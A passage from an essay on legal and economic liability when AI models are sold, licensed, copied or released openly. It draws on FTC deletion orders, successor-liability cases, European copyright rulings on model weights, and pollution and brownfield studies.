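Deleting the file from A's own page stops new downloads there but does not affect existing copies or fine-tuned versions. A corrected file helps the clinic only once C has noticed it, repeated its fine-tuning and replaced the clinic's version. A can ask other websites to remove their copies, but even a court order against A could not make it delete files on computers it doesn't control.

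### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models rather than repair them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled allegations that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to a similar order over data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent, and paid $1.5 million.

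The FTC usually writes deletion orders to cover the company's "successors and assigns", but those words alone do not bind every buyer. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the Supreme Court held that whether an order with this wording binds a successor depends on the successor's relationship with the company named in the order. In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), it upheld a labour board order against a buyer that had continued the business and knew of the seller's violation. By analogy, a buyer that takes over an AI business knowing of a deletion order would probably have to obey it. It is less clear that a licensee would, and an unconnected person who downloaded the weights before the order almost certainly would not.

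A free-and-clear sale may not remove the obligation either. In the GM case, the court ruled that a sale can clear only claims that are rights to payment, and an order to stop using a model is not obviously one. If the FTC discovered the problem only after the sale, it could also bring a case against the buyer for the buyer's own use of the model.

*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models, because the company may have had no right to the data. State attorneys general raised the same question in a filing on 20 November. If the sale goes ahead and a regulator later proves that the company had no right to the data, the buyer could lose the models it bought "as is".

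Deletion orders are better suited to unlawfully collected data than to latent faults such as backdoors. Deleting A's model would protect future patients, but D would receive nothing. It would also remove a service that hospitals might rely on, even though a simple filter could have prevented the harm.

### Whether weights are infringing copies

Copyright law could make the buyer, B, liable without any successor doctrine. Any unlawful copying of books during training was A's act, but if the finished weights contain a copy of a book, B makes another copy when it moves the file to its own computers. In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions about whether weights contain copies.

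In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making the model available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible file could be such a copy, but rejected the claim because the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. In December 2025 Getty received permission to appeal on this point.

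The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich after its models reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and do not store particular texts. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, that the weights therefore contained copies of them, and that the German exception for text and data mining did not apply. The judgment was open to appeal.

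The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The London judge considered a model that did not store the pictures, while the Munich court had evidence that specific lyrics could be recovered almost word for word. The laws also differ, since the British claim required an "infringing copy" and the German one a reproduction in any form. Under the Munich court's reasoning, weights would infringe copyright only in works the model had memorised, so a buyer would need to know which texts the model can reproduce as well as which ones A trained it on.

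If B runs A's memorising model on computers in Germany, B makes its own copy of the lyrics. A rights holder can get an injunction there without proving fault, but must prove at least carelessness to get damages. In the United States, innocence is generally no defence to copyright infringement, though it can reduce the damages. A court there can also order the destruction of infringing copies. Spencer Fane lists the status of a trained model as a question US courts have not answered. If US courts followed the Munich approach, a free-and-clear sale would not protect B from claims over copies it made after the purchase.

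C would face the same problem after downloading A's published weights, and so would a clinic that installed C's version on its own machines. The songwriter could pursue whoever had made the latest copy, even if A had dissolved years earlier. But D could not recover from B, C or the clinic merely because they had copied the file.

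## What liability on transfer does to care, prices and sales

Supporters of successor liability expect it to make developers more careful, because buyers will pay less for a model that may expose them to legal claims. Critics expect it to stop useful sales. Either prediction can be right, depending on what the buyer can find out and whether the companies can pay the claims. Economists have tested both predictions on polluting factories and old industrial land.

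### A 2% chance of a $500 million loss

Suppose company A's business, free of claims, is worth $100 million to company B but only $95 million to A's owners, because B can run it more cheaply. There is a 2% chance that A's past supply of the model leads to $500 million of claims, an expected loss of $10 million. Both companies know this and could pay the claims in full.

If the claims follow the business, B offers up to $90 million. If A keeps the claims, B offers up to $100 million and A's owners expect to lose $10 million of it later, so they can end up with $90 million either way. Keeping the business would be worth $85 million to them after the same claims, so they sell under both rules. Ronald Coase made the general point in 1960 that if rights are clear and bargaining costs almost nothing, it does not matter whom the law initially makes liable, as Akey and Appel (2020) recall in *The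 Limits of Limited Liability*.

Under both rules, A also has good reason to be careful. If spending $1 million on better data filtering halves the chance of the loss, A's owners gain $5 million through a higher price or lower claims. Choi (2007), in *Successor Liability and Asymmetric Information*, likewise finds that if the buyer knows as much about the liability as the seller, all beneficial sales take place and the seller takes the efficient level of care.

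The same reasoning applies to contaminated land, as Resources' *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Industrial Real Estate Development* explains, but only if everyone knows about the contamination and can estimate the clean-up cost fairly well.

### When the buyer cannot see the risk

Now suppose that half of the developers for sale filtered their data well and face a 0.4% chance of the loss, while the rest face 3.6%. The average is still 2%. B cannot tell them apart, so it offers $90 million for any of them. The owners of a careful developer refuse, because the business is worth $93 million to them after $2 million of expected claims. Only the owners of careless developers accept, and once buyers realise this, they offer at most $82 million. The careful developers go unsold, although each sale would have created $5 million of value.

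Economists call this adverse selection, which George Akerlof's "market for lemons" made famous. It also weakens the incentive to take care, because good filtering reduces expected claims by $16 million but does not raise the price if the buyer cannot see it. Choi finds both problems when the seller knows more than the buyer, and recommends that courts increase damages against sellers and reduce those against buyers. An earlier version, *Optimal Successor Liability*, concludes that higher damages against a surviving seller work better than higher damages against the buyer. The example shows why. If the claims stay with the seller, B can offer every developer $100 million. A careful developer then keeps $98 million after claims and a careless one $82 million, so both sell and taking care is profitable.

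A latent hazard differs from this example because A does not know about the fault either. If A knew no more than B, the sale could go ahead at the average price. But A usually knows how well it filtered the data and how thoroughly it tested the model, and it can get a higher price for that care only if B can check it. Training logs and test records therefore do more to encourage care than a promise that the model contains no backdoor.

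### Sellers that dissolve and buyers without other assets

Leaving the claims with A encourages care only if A survives. If A's owners can take $100 million and dissolve the company, the filtering saves them nothing. If the claims follow the business, the owners receive $90 million, and filtering that B can verify raises the price by $5 million. The case for successor liability is strongest when A dissolves and B can verify the filtering. If B cannot verify it, neither rule rewards care, though holding back part of the price or requiring insurance might.

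Successor liability can also stop a sale because the buyer has more money than the seller. Suppose A's only asset is its business. If the $500 million in claims arrives, A's owners lose only the $95 million business. Their expected loss is therefore $1.9 million, and keeping the business is worth $93.1 million to them. B has billions of dollars and would have to pay all $500 million, so it still offers $90 million and the sale fails. Patients also lose, because B could have paid their claims in full and A cannot. Matheson's *Successor Liability* describes how a sale exposes all of the buyer's assets to claims that a poor seller could not have paid.

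A new company with no other assets could outbid B. It can lose only the business, so its expected loss is $2 million and it can offer $98 million, $8 million more than B. Patients with $500 million of injuries could then collect at most $100 million, and probably much less, because the claims would ruin the business. The rule is meant to make the buyer pay for injuries, but here it would favour the buyer least able to pay. Character.AI's winning bidder is also a new company, though its owner may have had ordinary reasons for that. Requiring buyers to carry insurance would remove most of the new company's advantage.

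The law professor Mark Roe argued in *Mergers, Acquisitions and Tort* (1984) that owners could also avoid successor liability by breaking up the business. Suppose separate buyers would pay $92 million in total for A's weights, customer contracts and computers, and none of them would continue the business closely enough to inherit the claims. A's owners would take the $92 million and dissolve the company instead of selling it whole to B for $90 million. The break-up destroys $8 million of value, and the victims gain nothing. Owners who plan to dissolve the company prefer a break-up whenever it destroys less value than the expected claims would take off the price.

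*Preventing Successor Liability for Defective Products*, which advises buyers, also blames wider successor liability for uncertainty and "complex legal and logistical maneuvering". But owners may sell part of a company for other reasons. *How Asymmetric Information Affects the Market for the Sale of Corporate Assets* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes research on how gaps in information about value influence that decision. Splitting a business does not guarantee protection from liability, as the dispute over Hunter Boot showed.

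Roe's argument may apply more strongly to AI companies than to factories, which can lose much of their value if their machines go to different buyers. An AI company can license the same weights to several firms while its engineers join another, much as in a licence-and-hire deal.

### Pollution by subsidiaries

The incentive to take care is easier to test with pollution data because US factories must report their toxic releases every year. Akey and Appel used these reports to study the effects of *Bestfoods*, the 1998 Supreme Court ruling that narrowed parent companies' liability for their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Before the ruling, some regional appeals courts had held parents liable if they controlled a subsidiary or merely had the power to, while other courts already protected parents. So the ruling changed the law for about half of the plants in the study.

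Akey and Appel compared the change in pollution at these plants with the change at plants where the law had stayed much the same. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that changed equally for both groups. The data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by about 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, which suggests that the extra pollution came from less care rather than more production.

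The increase occurred mainly in subsidiaries close to insolvency. Shavell's theory predicts this, since a parent's liability matters most when the subsidiary cannot pay. Shares in the parents most exposed to the ruling gained about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing, so investors seem to have valued the protection.

The study relies on companies' own reports of their releases, although an EPA audit found that these estimates came within 3% of its surveyors' figures in most industries. Nearly 85% of the observations show no release into the ground, so a minority of plants and chemicals produced most of the result. The study also covers companies that already owned a polluter, not companies deciding whether to buy one.

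### Lenders and bankruptcy

Lenders can push a company to be careful, but they have less reason to if someone else pays for the harm. A 1996 law reduced lenders' exposure to clean-up costs on property that secured their loans. Bellon (2026), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, used EPA and census data to compare borrowers whose lenders gained different amounts of protection. Where lenders gained more, borrowers polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, with only small effects on production and employment. Lenders with more liability charged higher interest, giving borrowers a financial reason to pollute less. In a 2021 version of the paper, Bellon also found 17.54% more violations of environmental rules, with stronger effects among firms near bankruptcy.

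Another group of studies uses *United States v. Apex Oil*, in which a court held that some orders to clean up pollution survive bankruptcy, a view a federal appeals court upheld in 2009. Ohlrogge (2024) used the ruling as a natural experiment to study how bankruptcy law affects harm to the public, according to *Public Externality* (2025), a Plausibly Exogenous newsletter entry on research designs. This matters for AI because a bankrupt developer can often sell its models free of old claims. If creditors expect such a sale, they have less reason to press for safety while the developer is still in business.

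*Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) describes a study of the same ruling. The study compares heavy emitters of the affected chemicals with other plants, and compares companies likely to default with safer ones. After the first *Apex* decision in 2008, heavy polluters close to bankruptcy cut their toxic releases by 19.48% relative to their group's average. The Hoover Institution reports that the effects appeared nationwide, not just in the region bound by the appeals court's decisions.

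Laura Starks, who discussed that study at a conference, questioned whether such a large reduction was plausible. The ruling coincided with the 2008–09 recession, and 210 public companies filed for bankruptcy in 2009, up from 138 in 2008. The government also began to enforce pollution rules more strictly in 2009, which could have affected heavy polluters most. The ruling may therefore have caused only part of the reduction. The result still agrees in direction with the studies of *Bestfoods* and of lenders, in that companies near insolvency pollute less when somebody with money stands to lose from the pollution.

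### Old industrial land

The critics' best evidence is Sigman's *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land* (2009). US states have their own clean-up laws, and many changed them between 1989 and 2000. Thirteen states adopted joint and several liability, under which a buyer may have to pay the shares of bankrupt polluters. Sigman compared land prices and vacancy rates within cities as the rules changed.

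Industrial land in central cities was about 16% cheaper under joint and several liability, which supports the theory that buyers demand a discount. But when Sigman controlled for population and other local conditions, the difference shrank to about 9% and was no longer statistically significant. The effect on vacancy was more robust. The vacancy rate was 39% higher, enough to raise a city's industrial vacancy from 10% to about 14%. If prices had adjusted fully, the land should still have sold.

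Sigman found neither effect in the suburbs, where land is less likely to be contaminated. That makes it less likely that some other change in the state, such as a weak economy, caused the results. A separate survey of cities found about 90% more acres of unused, possibly contaminated land under joint and several liability, although with full controls this result was statistically significant only at a weaker level.

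Strict liability had no measurable effect on prices or vacancy. Sigman suggests that negligence rules may already have been so demanding that few landowners could avoid liability by proving they had taken care. The result is of limited use for AI, because nobody has settled what reasonable care requires of a developer, and a careful developer might well defeat a negligence claim.

The prices and vacancy rates were estimates by local estate agents, not records of sales. States may also have adopted stricter rules for reasons connected with their land markets. Sigman tested for this problem and did not find it, but could not rule it out for vacancy rates.

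Sigman also draws on earlier theory to explain why a lower price may not be enough to bring about a sale. A sale can reveal contamination that nobody would otherwise have found, so an owner may prefer to leave the land idle. A sale can also add a defendant, and Chang and Sigman argue in *The Effect of Joint and Several Liability Under Superfund on Brownfields* that this can raise the total that private parties expect to pay, even if none of them is insolvent. If the original developer and the buyer of a model were both fully liable, a sale could have the same effect.

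### The 2002 protection for buyers

Sigman concludes that protecting only buyers from joint and several liability might work better than reducing liability for everyone. Congress had done something similar in 2002, when it protected careful buyers of polluted land. Protecting buyers might make sellers less careful, since contamination would no longer reduce the price as much.

Chen (2025), in *Redeploying dirty assets*, found the reverse. After the reform, companies released fewer toxic chemicals, became less likely to go bankrupt and rose in value. Companies with weak finances and few assets accounted for most of the fall in pollution. Chen attributes this to the reform making their land easier to sell, which increased their wealth and gave them more to lose from taking risks.

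Chen's earlier paper, *Creditor Control of Environmental Activity*, found by contrast that the same protection increased ground pollution by 14–25% at companies that had recently broken the terms of their loans, with little effect on others. Lenders gain power over a borrower that breaks its loan terms, but they had less reason to use it against pollution once the protection helped contaminated land keep more of its resale value. Both papers find that the effects depend on financially weak companies, but they disagree about the direction, and it is not obvious how to reconcile them. Lawmakers should therefore not assume that a defence for careful buyers of models would make developers either more or less careful.

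A sale can also leave the hazard unchanged. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) studied companies that sold polluting plants under environmental pressure. The buyers faced weaker pressure and often had supply or joint-venture links with the sellers. Pollution did not fall after the sale, but the sellers gained better environmental ratings and lower compliance costs. A developer could similarly improve its reputation by selling a risky model to a less visible company that it continues to work with.

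### Evidence from AI deals and releases

None of these studies covers AI companies. Contract terms such as pedigree logs and holdbacks show that buyers bargain over hidden faults, but not how much the risk lowers prices or how many purchases it stops. Character.AI's auction is little help either, because its monthly losses, the families' lawsuits or the condition of its models might have led a buyer to bid low.

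The effect on open releases would be just as hard to measure. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI LEAD Act has become law. A developer might still have changed its plans because of either bill, but developers also stop publishing weights to protect revenue or keep an advantage over rivals.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may provide better evidence, because member states can choose whether to allow the defence for undiscoverable defects. Researchers could compare countries with and without it, much as Sigman compared states. But a developer usually offers the same model across the EU, so the strictest country's rule might influence its behaviour everywhere.

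### How far the evidence from land applies to models

The evidence on care probably applies to AI better than the evidence on sales does. A chemical company and an AI developer can both save money by taking fewer precautions when someone else will bear the loss. But the pollution studies concern releases that companies could measure. Liability can lead A to filter its data or pay for a backdoor scan, but A still cannot remove a fault that no available method would find.

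Researchers also lack a good way to measure care in AI. Developers do not file yearly reports on their models' faults comparable to those on toxic releases. If reported faults doubled after a new liability law, the models might have become worse, or developers might have searched harder.

Models are also harder to price. A land buyer can base a discount on the estimated clean-up cost, but scanning a model gives no comparable figure, and the harm depends on how people later use it. Sigman's results suggest that liability deterred buyers even when they could measure the hazard, so it could deter buyers of models more strongly.

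Copying a model makes the risk harder to insure because one fault can affect every copy. Suppose 100 hospitals each independently face a 2% chance of a $5 million loss from contaminated land. Their insurer should expect about $10 million of claims, with less than a 1% chance of paying more than $30 million. If the hospitals instead all run copies of one model, with a 2% chance of a fault that costs each of them $5 million, the expected claims are still $10 million, but there is a 2% chance that the insurer must pay $500 million at once. It would need far more capital and would probably charge more than the expected loss, so even a well-informed buyer might demand a discount larger than $10 million.

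Liability could also change the form of an AI deal more easily than that of a land deal. If the law made owners liable and protected licensees, as the AI LEAD Act largely would, a large firm could license the weights and leave their ownership with the start-up. A fall in sales of AI companies would then not prove that useful models had stopped reaching new users. If a sale is abandoned, the model, unlike vacant land, may stay in service with fewer engineers to maintain it, so patients could still be exposed to its faults.

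Weights, unlike land, can also move abroad. Sigman found no sign that liability in central cities pushed industry into the suburbs of the same state, but moving a factory is expensive. A developer can publish the same weights from another country at almost no cost. Courts in the victim's country may still apply local law, but collecting damages from a foreign company can be much harder.

An open release also has no sale price that could fall to reflect the risk. Liability could still make A filter its data better before publication, if A has enough money to care about the claims. Otherwise, liability would mainly affect whether A publishes at all, and withholding a model would do little to reduce the risk if copies were already circulating.
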